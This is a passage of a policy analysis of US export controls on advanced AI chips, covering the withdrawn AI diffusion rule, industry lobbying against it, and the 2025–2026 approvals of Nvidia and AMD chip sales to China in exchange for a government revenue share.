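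The exemption for recommender systems is also hard to enforce. Large internet companies use the same kinds of chips to recommend videos and to train language models, and can switch between the two by loading different software. A provider might notice a change in how the chips communicate or how much power they draw. But many customers, often for good commercial reasons, encrypt their data or rent whole machines that the provider doesn't look inside. The provider may therefore have to rely on the customer's description of its work, and BIS may have to rely on what the provider reports.

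The rule adds up capacity within one data centre and across closely networked ones, but it doesn't clearly count what a customer rents from unrelated companies. A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten operators without exceeding the threshold at any of them. No operator would know about the other nine, so none could report the full arrangement to BIS. Training one large model across all ten would be hard, but the developer could still run experiments or serve users.

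The rule gives BIS some ways to learn more. Licence applicants will have to explain their Chinese business, and BIS can refuse those who don't explain enough. Exporters' reports will show which American companies are receiving chips in the five countries. The "knowledge" standard also makes deliberate ignorance risky. But most of this information will come from companies that apply, report or keep honest records. An operator that claims to have no large Chinese customers doesn't apply for a licence on those grounds, and BIS can spare few of its end-use checks for data centres.

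BIS could narrow this gap by requiring the operator of every large data centre that uses controlled chips to report its biggest customers and how much capacity they rent, whether or not the operator thinks it needs a licence. BIS could then add up the totals across providers and check a random sample against billing records. These reports would cost far less than the identity checks proposed in 2024, because they would leave out the millions of customers who rent a server or two. Providers would have to trust BIS with commercially sensitive customer lists, as applicants for advance approval already do.

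## The campaign against the AI diffusion rule

On January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS released the AI diffusion rule. BIS's earlier chip controls had mostly applied to China and other countries it considered risky. The new rule would have required a licence, with many exceptions, to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world. Companies attacked it more openly than any earlier chip rule. Four months later, the Trump administration announced it would withdraw the rule.

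### What the rule required

The licence requirement covered the most powerful chips in entry 3A090 and the servers that contain them. BIS divided the world into three groups, and a buyer's treatment depended on where it was located and where it and its ultimate parent company were headquartered.

Buyers from the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could generally get chips without a licence. They had to certify that they would not pass the chips on to outsiders, or rent outsiders enough computing power to train the most advanced models. BIS kept its presumption of denial for China and the other countries under a US arms embargo. Every other country fell into a middle group, which included close partners such as Poland, Israel, Switzerland and Mexico (Goldman, 2025, *Nvidia lashes out at Biden’s last-minute export controls on AI chips*).

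BIS capped licensed sales to each middle-group country at a total of 790 million TPP through 2027. This allowed about 49,900 H100s, roughly one cluster of the size that Biden's 2023 AI order had singled out. Because BIS counted computing power rather than chips, a country buying newer, faster chips would have reached its cap with fewer of them. The price of computing power usually falls with each generation, so the same cap would probably have been worth less to Nvidia every year.

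There were several ways to buy chips in the middle group, and only ordinary licences counted towards the country's cap:

| Route | Limit in TPP | In H100s | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders | 26.9 million per buyer per year | 1,700 | Buyer certifies its total; no distributors |
| Ordinary licences | 790 million per country through 2027 | 50,000 | Presumption of approval until the cap is full, then denial |
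| Ordinary licences after a government agreement | Up to 1.58 billion per country | 100,000 | The country gives Washington security assurances |
| National validated end user | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027, per company and country | 40,000 to 320,000 | BIS approves the company's security |
| Universal validated end user | A share of the company's own total | No fixed number | Headquarters in the US or one of the 18 allies |

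The last route, universal status, allowed large cloud firms to build data centres almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries without applying for a licence each time. A firm with this status could place no more than 25% of its AI computing power in the middle group of countries, and no more than 7% in any one of them. An American firm also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States.

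An American cloud provider that owned the equivalent of a million H100s could put 70,000 of them in Poland, which is more than the whole country could import under ordinary licences. A provider with 20,000 chips could put only 1,400 there, fewer than any buyer could get through the small-order exception. Universal status was therefore worth much more to Microsoft, Google or Amazon than to a smaller competitor, although the competitor could apply for national status instead.

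BIS based the limits for national status on its estimate of how large the clusters for training the best models would become, and set them so that companies could stay about 12 months behind. The limits were to grow eightfold in two years. To make the estimate, BIS had to predict what a few companies would build, and those companies knew their plans better than anyone in government did.

BIS also required licences for exporting the weights of the most advanced closed AI models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and developers of closed models keep them private. BIS exempted open models. This favoured companies such as Meta that published their weights.

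Nvidia had the least to gain from the rule because it wants to sell to a Polish start-up as much as to Microsoft, and the rule limited both. The large cloud firms faced limits too, but so did their local competitors, often tighter ones. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at Oracle, wrote in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (2025) that supporters in government described the rule as protecting American cloud companies from foreign competition, and he replied that "we don't need a ride".

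### From Oracle's first post to Nvidia's statement

Oracle began the public campaign before BIS had published anything. In *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons*, published on December 19, 2024, Oracle's Glueck (2024) called the proposal the worst government technology idea in history, worse than the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption chip that would have let the US government decode private conversations.

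The next day, five trade groups, including the chip industry's SIA, wrote to Biden's chief of staff and National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan. They sent copies of their letter, SIIA's *Proposed Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips and Compute Framework* (2024), to the secretaries of State and Commerce, the White House budget office and two congressional committees. They did not list BIS as a recipient, which suggests that they saw the rule as a political decision by then.

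They argued that country caps would push buyers towards Chinese suppliers and that BIS lacked the staff for a worldwide licensing system. The second argument looks strong, because BIS estimated that the rule would add only 800 submissions, even though it had expected about 3,000 notices a year from the much narrower notification scheme of October 2023.

The groups also complained that companies would have to add up global sales, including their competitors', to know whether a country had reached its cap. This was a reasonable worry about the draft, but BIS took on most of that work itself. It set up a public dashboard of how much computing power it had licensed to each country (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025).

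The groups had also heard that the government classed the rule as not economically significant, meaning its effects would be below $200 million a year. Even at the price of the weaker H20, about $12,000 per chip, the chips allowed under one country's cap would be worth about $600 million over three years, and more than a hundred countries had such caps. In the published rule, BIS estimated the paperwork burden but not the lost sales.

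Glueck's second post, on January 5, was longer and much more specific. Breaking Defense (2025) inferred that Glueck had seen a near-final draft of the rule, and the post does use the rule's internal acronyms and give the rule's length as over 200 pages. Glueck wrote that the rule would shrink the global chip market for American firms by 80%, but showed no calculation. The figure is hard to believe, because the United States and its 18 allies include many of the largest buyers and the middle group could still buy a lot of chips.

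Other details in the post can be compared with the final text. Glueck expected companies to have 60 days to comply, but BIS gave them 120. Glueck also described the small-order exception as a cap on whole countries, so low that it was "essentially a null set", but in the published rule the limit applied to each buyer. Glueck may have misread the draft, or BIS may have changed it in the last week. If BIS extended the deadline because companies complained, the extension was the campaign's only visible success under Biden, and it gave companies two more months to persuade his successor.

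SIA also appealed on its own in January, objecting that the administration was rushing out a major change days before a transition and without meaningful industry input, but BIS released the rule.

Nvidia responded the same day with a statement by Ned Finkle, its head of government affairs, who called the rule "misguided" and accused the administration of trying to "rig market outcomes". Finkle also praised the first Trump administration for laying the foundation of America's success in AI. Goldman noted that such a statement was unusual for a company that had generally let trade associations speak for it. Only a month earlier, Jensen Huang had described Nvidia's dealings with the Biden administration as "great".

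### Repeal or repair

The companies all disliked the rule but agreed less on what should replace it. Nvidia offered no alternative in its January statement and looked forward to a return to earlier policies. Oracle wanted the rule scrapped but accepted some controls. Glueck suggested restricting AI for weapons of mass destruction and the training of the most advanced models, and monitoring the few data centres large enough for such training. Glueck argued that nobody could hide these data centres because they use enormous amounts of power.

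That would have been much simpler than regulating chip sales to more than a hundred countries, but it would have done little to stop a buyer in Malaysia from sending a few thousand chips on to China. Glueck called worries about diversion "unfounded" because companies tightly controlled the supply of chips, though mainly the companies themselves could check that claim.

After the inauguration, Oracle adapted its argument to the new administration. In *America Last* on February 4, Glueck (2025) described the rule as Biden's and wrote that there was "no daylight" between the technology industry and Washington's China hawks.

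Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote on the company's blog on February 27 that the administration should drop the numerical caps on middle-group countries but keep the security standards for data centres. This would have suited Microsoft, which could afford the standards more easily than a small provider could. Without the caps, its foreign customers would also have had less reason to fear running out of supply. Oracle disliked the standards almost as much as the caps. The standards included FedRAMP High, which the US government uses for its most sensitive unclassified data. Glueck wrote that existing commercial data centres abroad did not meet it and had no reason to.

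Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, took the opposite side from Nvidia. On April 30, two weeks before companies had to comply, it urged the administration to keep the rule's three country groups and tighten other parts of it. It wanted more money for enforcement and a lower limit on orders that didn't need a licence, because smugglers could split a large purchase into several small ones. It also proposed letting middle-group countries with secure data centres obtain more chips through agreements with Washington.

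Anthropic also had a commercial interest. It buys computing power and competes with Chinese developers, so controls that left those developers short of chips would help it. Anthropic had mentioned smugglers who hid chips in a fake pregnancy bump and in a shipment of live lobsters, and an Nvidia spokesperson replied that American firms should innovate instead of telling "tall tales". Customs officers had found components hidden in both ways, but these were apparently ordinary processors and graphics cards, not data-centre chips. Nvidia was right that a rack of AI servers is too large to hide under clothing, but this didn't answer Anthropic's point about small orders, because a smuggler could order chips through a shell company instead of hiding them.

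### Secrecy, gaming PCs and Huawei

The most common complaint was that the government had written the rule without industry input. Finkle said it was "drafted in secret", and Glueck wrote that there had been no consultation. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), however, reports ten months of engagement with industry representatives, members of Congress, allies and others, but doesn't name the companies or describe what officials asked them. BIS wrote that it had worked with other departments and "technical experts" but did not mention its advisory committees, which it had credited with helping to revise the 2022 limits.

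Both accounts could be true. Officials may have discussed the general problem with companies for months but shown them little of the text, at least until December. Still, one company published a detailed attack on a draft eight days before the rule's release, so it knew at least some of what the draft said. BIS also gave companies more time than under its earlier chip rules, which required them to comply before the comment period closed. This time both deadlines were May 15, and BIS explained that it wanted companies to be able to comment before they had to comply. Glueck's objection that an interim final rule is "every bit final" was therefore weaker than it would have been in 2022.

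Finkle's claim that the rule would control technology found in gaming PCs was true in a narrow sense. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming chip was powerful enough to come under the worldwide licence requirement. But in the same rule, BIS extended an existing exception for chips not designed or marketed for data centres to every country except those under an arms embargo. A shop in Warsaw could have kept selling gaming computers without applying for a licence. Exporters would have had a little extra work to check that the exception applied.

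Oracle had a better version of this argument. Cloud companies use the same data-centre chips to detect bank fraud, recommend films and train advanced models, and the caps applied equally to all these uses. The White House replied that the "overwhelming majority" of chip orders were small enough to need no licence, especially those from universities and hospitals. That may well be right, but it refers to orders, not chips. If a few cloud providers place most of the large orders, nearly all orders could be exempt even though most chips were not. Nvidia could have used its sales figures to show whether most chips were exempt.

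Opponents mainly argued that foreign buyers would turn to China, in practice to Huawei, its leading designer of AI chips. Breaking Defense compared the danger to drones, where Chinese makers took over the world market after Washington limited American exports. A quick shift to Huawei would have required buyers to reach the rule's limit on American chips and Huawei to have chips to spare. Few countries were likely to reach the limit of 50,000 H100s in the first year, and Huawei was struggling to make enough chips for China.

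The argument is more convincing over a longer period. A government planning data centres for the next decade might hesitate to depend on a supplier whose sales Washington had capped, especially as BIS had set no limits for the years after 2027. But under the rule, a country could double its cap by agreement, and its companies could apply for national status, which had separate and much higher limits. Nobody can test either prediction, because BIS never enforced the rule.

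BIS justified the rule mainly as a way to prevent diversion. It cited reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy chips in countries where no licence was necessary, and said that a worldwide licence requirement would let it see where chips were going. It also wanted developers to train the most advanced models in the United States and allied countries. The White House presented the small-order exception as an improvement on the existing system. That was true for the 40 or so countries, such as Saudi Arabia, where buyers had needed licences since 2023, but the rule was a new restriction for countries such as Poland and Mexico, where they had needed none.

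### The withdrawal

BIS announced on May 13, 2025, two days before the compliance date, that it would rescind the rule. It told its enforcement officers not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). In the announcement, BIS repeated the opponents' arguments that the rule would stifle innovation and burden companies, and added that it would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

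The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made its decision before the comment period ended, so the formal comments probably mattered less than what companies had said in public and in private. The docket listed 67 comments by May 17 (BIS, 2025), more than for either of the earlier chip rules.

Miller & Chevalier reported that the diffusion rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in mid-2026, despite the announcement of its end, and that BIS planned to remove it by the end of September. BIS missed that date by seven weeks. Its November 2026 rule removed most of the text, including the controls on model weights, and restored the licence requirements that some countries had faced before 2025.

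Morrison Foerster noted that BIS kept two parts of the rule. One is a licence exception for companies that develop, make or store AI chips abroad. BIS had created it to avoid disrupting their supply chains, and it is plainly useful to chipmakers. The other extends BIS's authority over foreign-made chips to every destination in the world.

### A gap for Chinese subsidiaries

The 18 months between announcement and removal caused a legal problem that nobody seems to have planned. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with a Chinese headquarters or parent, even if the chips were going to Singapore. In the diffusion rule, BIS rewrote the paragraph containing this requirement to require a licence for every destination, which made a separate mention of Chinese subsidiaries unnecessary. When BIS then said it would not enforce the diffusion rule,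 it did not restore the old paragraph.

Some exporters asked whether the older requirement had been suspended too. Chinese companies had meanwhile bought advanced chips through subsidiaries they set up in Singapore, Malaysia and elsewhere, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). On May 29, 2026, an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began to circulate in Washington, alleging that no restrictions on such sales remained. BIS said in guidance published two days later, on a Sunday, that companies "must continue to obtain an export license" if the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China or another embargoed country.

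BIS maintained that the requirement had applied without interruption since 2023. But according to Tech Times, Bloomberg reported that some officials privately thought the administration had left a gap and had spent the week arguing about it. They also disagreed about whether companies had used the gap to ship Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, to Chinese-linked firms in Southeast Asia.

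BIS has the better legal argument. A licence requirement for every destination includes Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore, and the rewritten regulations also explicitly kept a presumption of denial for them. An exporter who read the text and applied for a licence would have been safe. But BIS had told exporters to disregard part of that text without saying which part, and took a year to clarify it. A company accused of selling to such a subsidiary in that year could plausibly say it had relied on the agency's own announcement. BIS could have avoided the dispute by issuing a short rule in May 2025 to restore the old paragraph.

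There is no sign that companies lobbied for this gap. They had asked for the diffusion rule to end quickly, and stopping enforcement was the fastest way to do that.

### Lobbying or the election

The companies' campaign failed under Biden and succeeded under Trump with much the same arguments. In December and January, the main trade groups, the dominant chipmaker and a large cloud provider all opposed the rule, and they obtained at most a longer deadline. The rule therefore probably would not have been withdrawn without the change of administration. It is harder to judge whether the new administration would have withdrawn it without the lobbying.

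The campaign didn't make the withdrawal inevitable. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) predicted in January that the concerns behind the rule would continue to motivate Trump's officials, and Goldman thought Trump might be as hawkish as Biden. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day but left the diffusion rule in place for nearly four months. In April his administration restricted exports of Nvidia's H20 chip, which cost the company billions of dollars, so the administration was not simply doing what Nvidia wanted.

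The administration also had its own reasons to dislike the rule. Fixed caps gave every middle-group country the same terms, but a president who prefers individual deals would want to decide which countries get more. Goldman had suggested that Trump might use chip licences as bargaining points in trade talks. On the day of the announcement, Trump was in Saudi Arabia, a middle-group country, where Nvidia announced a sale of thousands of its newest chips to a state-owned AI company. Foreign governments had also been complaining, including European Union officials who feared losing access to chips.

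Lobbying probably had more effect on how the new administration loosened the rule than on whether it did. The administration disliked the caps, but it could have removed them and kept the rest of the rule, as Microsoft proposed, or doubled them while it wrote something better. Instead, it dropped the whole rule with no replacement ready, which was closest to what Nvidia and Oracle had asked for. The industry's argument also became official policy in July 2025, when the administration used its AI Action Plan to call for exporting American AI technology to all countries willing to join an American AI alliance.

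That policy later changed. Commerce denied reports that it would bring back the diffusion rule, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*, but in November 2026 the government imposed lic requirements on five countries from the old middle group. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called this the first policy response to the scandal around Huang. Nvidia, which had campaigned against the rule from the day BIS released it, now needs permission to sell its best chips to a Malaysian company. The large American cloud companies are exempt from the licences if they file the required reports, and the limits of 7%, 25% and 50% on where they could put their chips are gone, so they are better off than they would have been under Biden's rule.

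## Lobbying the White House, Commerce and Congress over chip sales to China

BIS's engineers can calculate how powerful a chip is, but the officials above them, and ultimately the president, decide whether China should have it, unless Congress settles the question by law. From the spring of 2025, Nvidia mainly lobbied these officials, the president and Congress to allow sales to China, and Jensen Huang often made the case in person. AMD got similar terms with much less publicity.

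### The H20 halt and its reversal

Huang's personal access to Trump did not at first prevent restrictions on the H20. He dined at Trump's Mar-a-Lago club in early April 2025, and WBHM public radio's *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* reported that the government had dropped its plan to restrict the chip. But on April 9 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence after all.

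Huang spent the next three months trying to change Trump's mind. According to OODA Loop's *How Nvidia's Jensen Huang Persuaded Trump to Sell A.I. Chips to China*, he travelled with the president and courted White House officials who favoured global business. He argued that restrictions would push Chinese companies towards self-reliance, according to TBPN's *Jensen Huang's behind-the-scenes White House deal unlocked H20 chip sales to China* (2025). He also offered $500 billion of investment in the United States. In July the government promised Nvidia its licences, which Sims, in *Trump briefly considered breaking up Nvidia to spur competition, then backed off*, credited to a visit by Huang to Washington. Trump said he had thought about splitting up the company until he learned more about the chip business.

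Trade talks with China are another possible explanation. BIS reportedly held back new controls on China during that year's tariff negotiations, according to the Congressional Research Service. In July it also lifted licence requirements on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to American firms. Allowing H20 sales may have been another concession in those negotiations. Both explanations could be right, since Trump had more reason to listen to Huang when seeking a deal with Beijing.

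Neither explanation has much to do with the chip itself. In August, BIS approved the same H20 that the government had restricted in April, when it feared that Chinese buyers would put the chips in supercomputers. Nothing public suggests that BIS's technical staff had found a reason to stop worrying about this.

### The government's 15% share

BIS approved sales of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 to China on the condition that the US government receive 15% of the proceeds. Chinese companies had ordered about $16 billion worth of H20s before the April restriction, so the government would have received about $2.4 billion if Nvidia had delivered them all.

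The legal basis for this payment is doubtful. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 export control law bars BIS from charging fees for considering or issuing a licence. The Congressional Research Service raised both problems but noted that the payment's legality would depend on facts that were still emerging, such as how the payments worked. A court might never rule on it, because the companies best placed to sue wanted the licences.

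Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House China committee, objected that the government should not risk national security to raise revenue. Some former officials pointed out that Washington had previously refused to bargain with Beijing over export controls. Before August 2025, BIS had no financial reason to approve a sale rather than deny it, but under the arrangement each approval could bring in money.

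### How Huang and Trump settled on 25%

The H200, which Nvidia announced in 2023, has 6.7 times the computing power of the H20. It matches the H100 in computing power and has more memory than either. BIS wrote its 2022 and 2023 rules to keep chips like this out of China.

Huang met Trump and then a group of Republican senators on December 3, 2025 (Brown, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators*). Five days later, Trump approved the sale of the H200 to China in return for 25% of the revenue.

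Huang described the negotiation a year later in an interview with two House committees. *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026) reports that, by Huang's account, Trump first asked for 50% and Huang suggested 15%. "And then when he decided 25 percent, I accepted that," Huang said. The 25% share is well established, but the account of how they reached it comes only from Huang, who gave it under oath, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026).

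If the account is accurate, Trump and Huang, whose company was subject to the controls, decided between them what Nvidia would pay for access to China. Compared with Trump's opening figure, the final one saved Nvidia $2.5 billion on every $10 billion of sales. Huang called the chance to compete in China "a big gift for us" and said Nvidia had left behind a market of about $100 billion a year.

### A rule written to fit the chips

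The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a rule on January 15, 2026, about five weeks after Trump's decision. For exports from the United States to users in China or Macau, the rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review if a chip had a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS named the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples but did not explain how it had chosen the two limits.

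The choice is fairly clear from the companies' published specifications. The H200's TPP is 15,832, the same as the H100's. The MI325X performs 1,307.4 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,307.4 × 16, or 20,918. The table also includes the B200, one of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

| Chip | TPP | Share of the TPP limit | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Share of the bandwidth limit |
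|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 75% | 4,800 | 74% |
| AMD MI325X | 20,918 | 99.6% | 6,000 | 92% |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 171% | 8,000 | 123% |

The TPP limit is only 82 points above the score of AMD's MI325X, so BIS almost certainly rounded up from that chip. BIS could have admitted the H200 and excluded the MI325X by setting the limits at 16,000 for TPP and 5,000 GB/s for memory bandwidth. It instead set them high enough for Nvidia's main American competitor too, although public attention was on Huang and the H200. The limits keep out Blackwell, which Trump had not approved.

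In 2022 and 2023 BIS set the limits, and Nvidia then designed chips to fit them. This time BIS wrote the limits to fit a chip the president had already chosen. The bureau's technical staff may still have had useful work to do on the wording and conditions, but they were no longer deciding how much computing power China could safely have.

BIS gave a brief reason for the change, writing that it was necessary to secure the "national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI. It did not explain how selling China chips 3.3 times as powerful as the 2023 limit would do this. It mentioned neither Huawei nor the government's 25% share. The conditions have a clearer purpose, which BIS described as making sure that China's computing capabilities did not exceed America's and that exports did not use up factory capacity needed for American customers. An applicant has to meet these conditions, among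 others:

- The exports must not delay any order from an American customer or divert factory capacity from chips for American users.
- The total computing power exported to China and Macau in a given chip can be no more than half of what the company has shipped to American customers in that chip.
- No military or weapons user may receive the chips or use them remotely, and the buyer must have procedures to prevent this.
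- The applicant must list the intended remote users in China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment before it leaves the country.

The 50% cap rules out selling chips made only for China, as Nvidia did with the A800 and H20. Such a chip would have no American sales, so its export allowance would be zero. BIS also wrote that the policy covered only chips already on sale in the United States when the rule came out. This made the rule stricter than earlier ones in this respect, although Nvidia had less need for a weakened chip once it could apply to sell the H200.

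The testing condition also means that chips made in Taiwan have to enter the United States before going to China. The government could therefore collect its share as an import duty, which may ease the legal problem because the ban on export taxes doesn't cover import duties.

Oddly, the rule was stricter on Chinese companies' data centres abroad than on those in China. A Chinese cloud company could apply for H200s for a data centre in Shanghai and get case-by-case review. An application for the same chips for its data centre in Singapore still faced a presumption of denial, even though American inspectors would probably find that site easier to visit. BIS gave no reason for this.

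BIS relies heavily on the applicant's own figures. An outside laboratory checks the chip's performance, which BIS could already find out fairly easily. Nvidia supplies its own data on American sales, unfilled orders and factory capacity. BIS wrote that it would routinely check the certifications by "any methods it deems appropriate", but few outsiders know how much capacity Nvidia has booked at its manufacturer or what it would have made there instead.

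### Pressure on the licensing staff

Under a presumption of denial, a licensing officer who refuses an application is following the stated policy. Case-by-case review gives officials much more discretion, so it matters more who can pressure them.

In November 2026 The Information reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff in recent months to speed up H200 approvals. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarised the report, which relied on three unnamed people with knowledge of the matter. Two of the three said Kessler had sometimes told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections. Stanciuc had not independently verified the report, so these claims remain allegations.

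Even if the claim is true, Kessler didn't necessarily break any rules. Commerce may decide against another department, which can then appeal. But an official at Defense or State might not bother to appeal to defend a policy the president had already abandoned, in which case the right to appeal would have little effect.

According to Cameron, licence files released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee on November 19 showed that Commerce had approved the sale of nearly 580,000 H200s to Chinese companies. Those chips have a combined total processing performance (TPP) of about 9.2 billion, more than 11 times what Biden's diffusion rule would have let a country like Poland import under ordinary licences through 2027. Under the 50% cap, Nvidia could export all of them only if it had shipped at least 1.16 million H200s to American customers.

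The committee said that the approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. Approving them may not have breached the January rule's ban on military users, because the rule uses the export regulations' definition of a military end user, which is separate from the Pentagon's list. BIS could therefore approve a sale to a listed company if it judged that the buyer and use met the rule's conditions.

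US approval also didn't guarantee that the chips would reach China. In May 2026 Semafor reported that Nvidia had not sold a single H200 there. Stanciuc reported that by November H200s were piling up in Hong Kong because Beijing was withholding its own approvals, and that Nvidia's interim chief executive had told investors the company had stopped selling licensed chips of that generation to China. If Kessler did rush the licences, he was approving sales that the Chinese government was largely blocking.

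### What the companies spent

Nvidia had a small lobbying operation when the controls began. It had been spending about $350,000 a year, according to Legis1, a site that tracks lobbying, but it spent more than $1.7 million in the first half of 2025. According to *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings* (Pritchard, 2026), Nvidia's own team reported $4.97 million for all of 2025, about 14 times the earlier level. Nearly two thirds of that came in the second half of the year, when Nvidia won both the H20 licences and approval of the H200.

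The number of people lobbying for Nvidia rose from 4 in 2022 to 34, according to *Brian Mast* (Turner, 2026). Legis1 counted only five in-house lobbyists, so most of the others probably worked for outside firms. Two of the five had previously represented Intel, one of them on export controls. One outside contract added ten people, including a former chief of staff to the House Democratic leader. Legis1 believed another was Ed Royce, a former chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which oversees BIS.

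CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reported in December 2026 that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had helped run a nearly $10.5 million lobbying effort to preserve the industry's sales to China. Teter has long sat on the board of the chip industry's trade group, SIA. Three sources told CBS that he spoke to senior officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, several times a day.

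CBS's $10.5 million figure is harder to confirm than the individual filings. According to Turner, SIA spent $1.8 million on lobbying in 2025, its highest total ever, so it did not spend the $10.5 million by itself. SIA and Nvidia, which spent $4.97 million, together account for about $6.8 million. Pritchard could not trace the other $3.7 million in the filings. CBS may have counted other companies or a longer period.

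One former industry group official said that Teter had co-opted SIA to fight stricter controls on sales to China, and another said that he had come to dominate it. If they are right, some of SIA's recent positions reflected Nvidia's priorities more than those of SIA's other members. Nvidia policy requires Teter, as general counsel, to approve any lobbying in advance, so his involvement in lobbying is not suspicious in itself.

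These sums are tiny compared with what was at stake. Nvidia's lobbying budget for 2025 was less than a thousandth of the $5.5 billion it expected to lose on the H20 restriction. Spending totals are also a poor measure of Nvidia's influence, because a phone call from Huang to Trump costs almost nothing, and lobbying reports list topics and amounts but not what anyone said.

### The bills in Congress

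Congress was less receptive than the White House. In September 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia Gain Support Before Senate Vote* described a growing fight over the GAIN AI Act, which would have made companies such as Nvidia offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to foreign-owned ones. Supporters called it "a measured, technical, and time-sensitive solution" and wanted companies to show that exports would not worsen shortages at home. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill, but negotiators left it out of the final law that December.

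A month later BIS adopted a weaker version of what the bill's supporters had wanted, making companies certify that H200 exports would not delay American orders. The requirement applies only to chips going to China and Macau, and BIS can drop it whenever the president likes, whereas only Congress could have repealed the bill if it had become law.

Nvidia also lobbied on the Chip Security Act, a bill about verifying the location of exported chips, according to Legis1. The AI OVERWATCH Act threatened Nvidia's arrangement with Trump more directly, because as introduced it would let Congress review and block licences for advanced chips, much as it can with arms sales. House members added it to the 2027 defence bill in July 2026, and Nvidia and AMD lobbied the administration to remove or soften the bill's chip provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills,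 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren publicly pressed Trump to keep Huang out of negotiations.

By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The two chambers still had to agree on a single text. The GAIN AI Act had failed at this stage a year earlier. The stage favours companies with allies in the White House, because a few negotiators can drop a provision without a separate vote.

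### Huang's resignation and return

In the second week of November 2026, Nvidia announced that Huang was resigning, after reports of his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation for smuggling Nvidia chips. US officials suspect her of having ties to Chinese intelligence, according to *What Jensen Huang Told Congress Behind Closed Doors* (Bower, 2026). Huang disputes the allegation that she is a Chinese asset, and Beijing denies that she was a spy. The relationship doesn't show that anyone influenced American export policy through Huang.

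*What Trump Did After the Nvidia Warnings* (Barber, 2026), citing The New York Times, reports that intelligence officials briefed Trump twice about the relationship and that he took no action after the first briefing, in late 2025. After the second, he took Huang to Beijing. Two days before Nvidia announced the resignation, Trump phoned Huang and urged him to fight for his job. Nvidia had also pledged $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom.

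Nvidia does not appear to have pushed for Huang to join Trump's trip to Beijing in May 2026. Huang had discussed with Trump how his presence might attract unwanted attention to chip sales, and he was not on the original list of travellers. Trump called him after seeing reports that he wasn't coming, and Huang flew to Alaska to join the president's plane, Semafor reported.

Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on November 23. *How Trump, Vance and a war room brought Jensen Huang back* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump and Vice President JD Vance had pushed the board to take him back, and Trump publicly claimed credit. Presidents very rarely help choose the head of a company whose exports their administration licenses. Trump also said he had considered having the government take a stake in Nvidia. If it did, the government would profit from a licence as a shareholder as well as through its 25%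 share.

Barber suggests testing for favouritism by comparing Nvidia's treatment with that of other companies that wanted to sell advanced chips to China. AMD, the obvious comparison, got the same 15% terms in August 2025, and BIS set the January 2026 limits to fit AMD's chip. This suggests Nvidia won a policy change rather than a private exemption, although AMD may have benefited from a change that only Huang could have obtained.

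### The inquiries

After Huang resigned, the top Democrats on the Senate Finance and House Ways and Means committees opened an inquiry into the administration's dealings with Nvidia, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*. As the minority, they had little power to compel anyone to answer. The December 1 House interview was more important because the Republican chairmen of the Foreign Affairs and China committees ran it.

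Lawmakers learned less from Jensen Huang's interview than they had hoped. Bower reported that, by the chairmen's count, Huang said "I do not recall" 138 times. He couldn't answer some questions about his communications with the administration, or about basic facts on Megaspeed listed in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). White House lawyers had sent Huang's team guidance beforehand, asking him to consider how his answers might affect foreign policy and national security. Huang's lawyer said the White House had not told them to withhold information.

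Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the testimony showed that the administration had "put U.S. national security up for sale". The testimony supports part of this, because Huang described haggling with Trump over the government's share of the revenue. But it doesn't show that Trump would have refused to allow H200 sales to China without the payment, or that the ballroom pledge influenced his decision.

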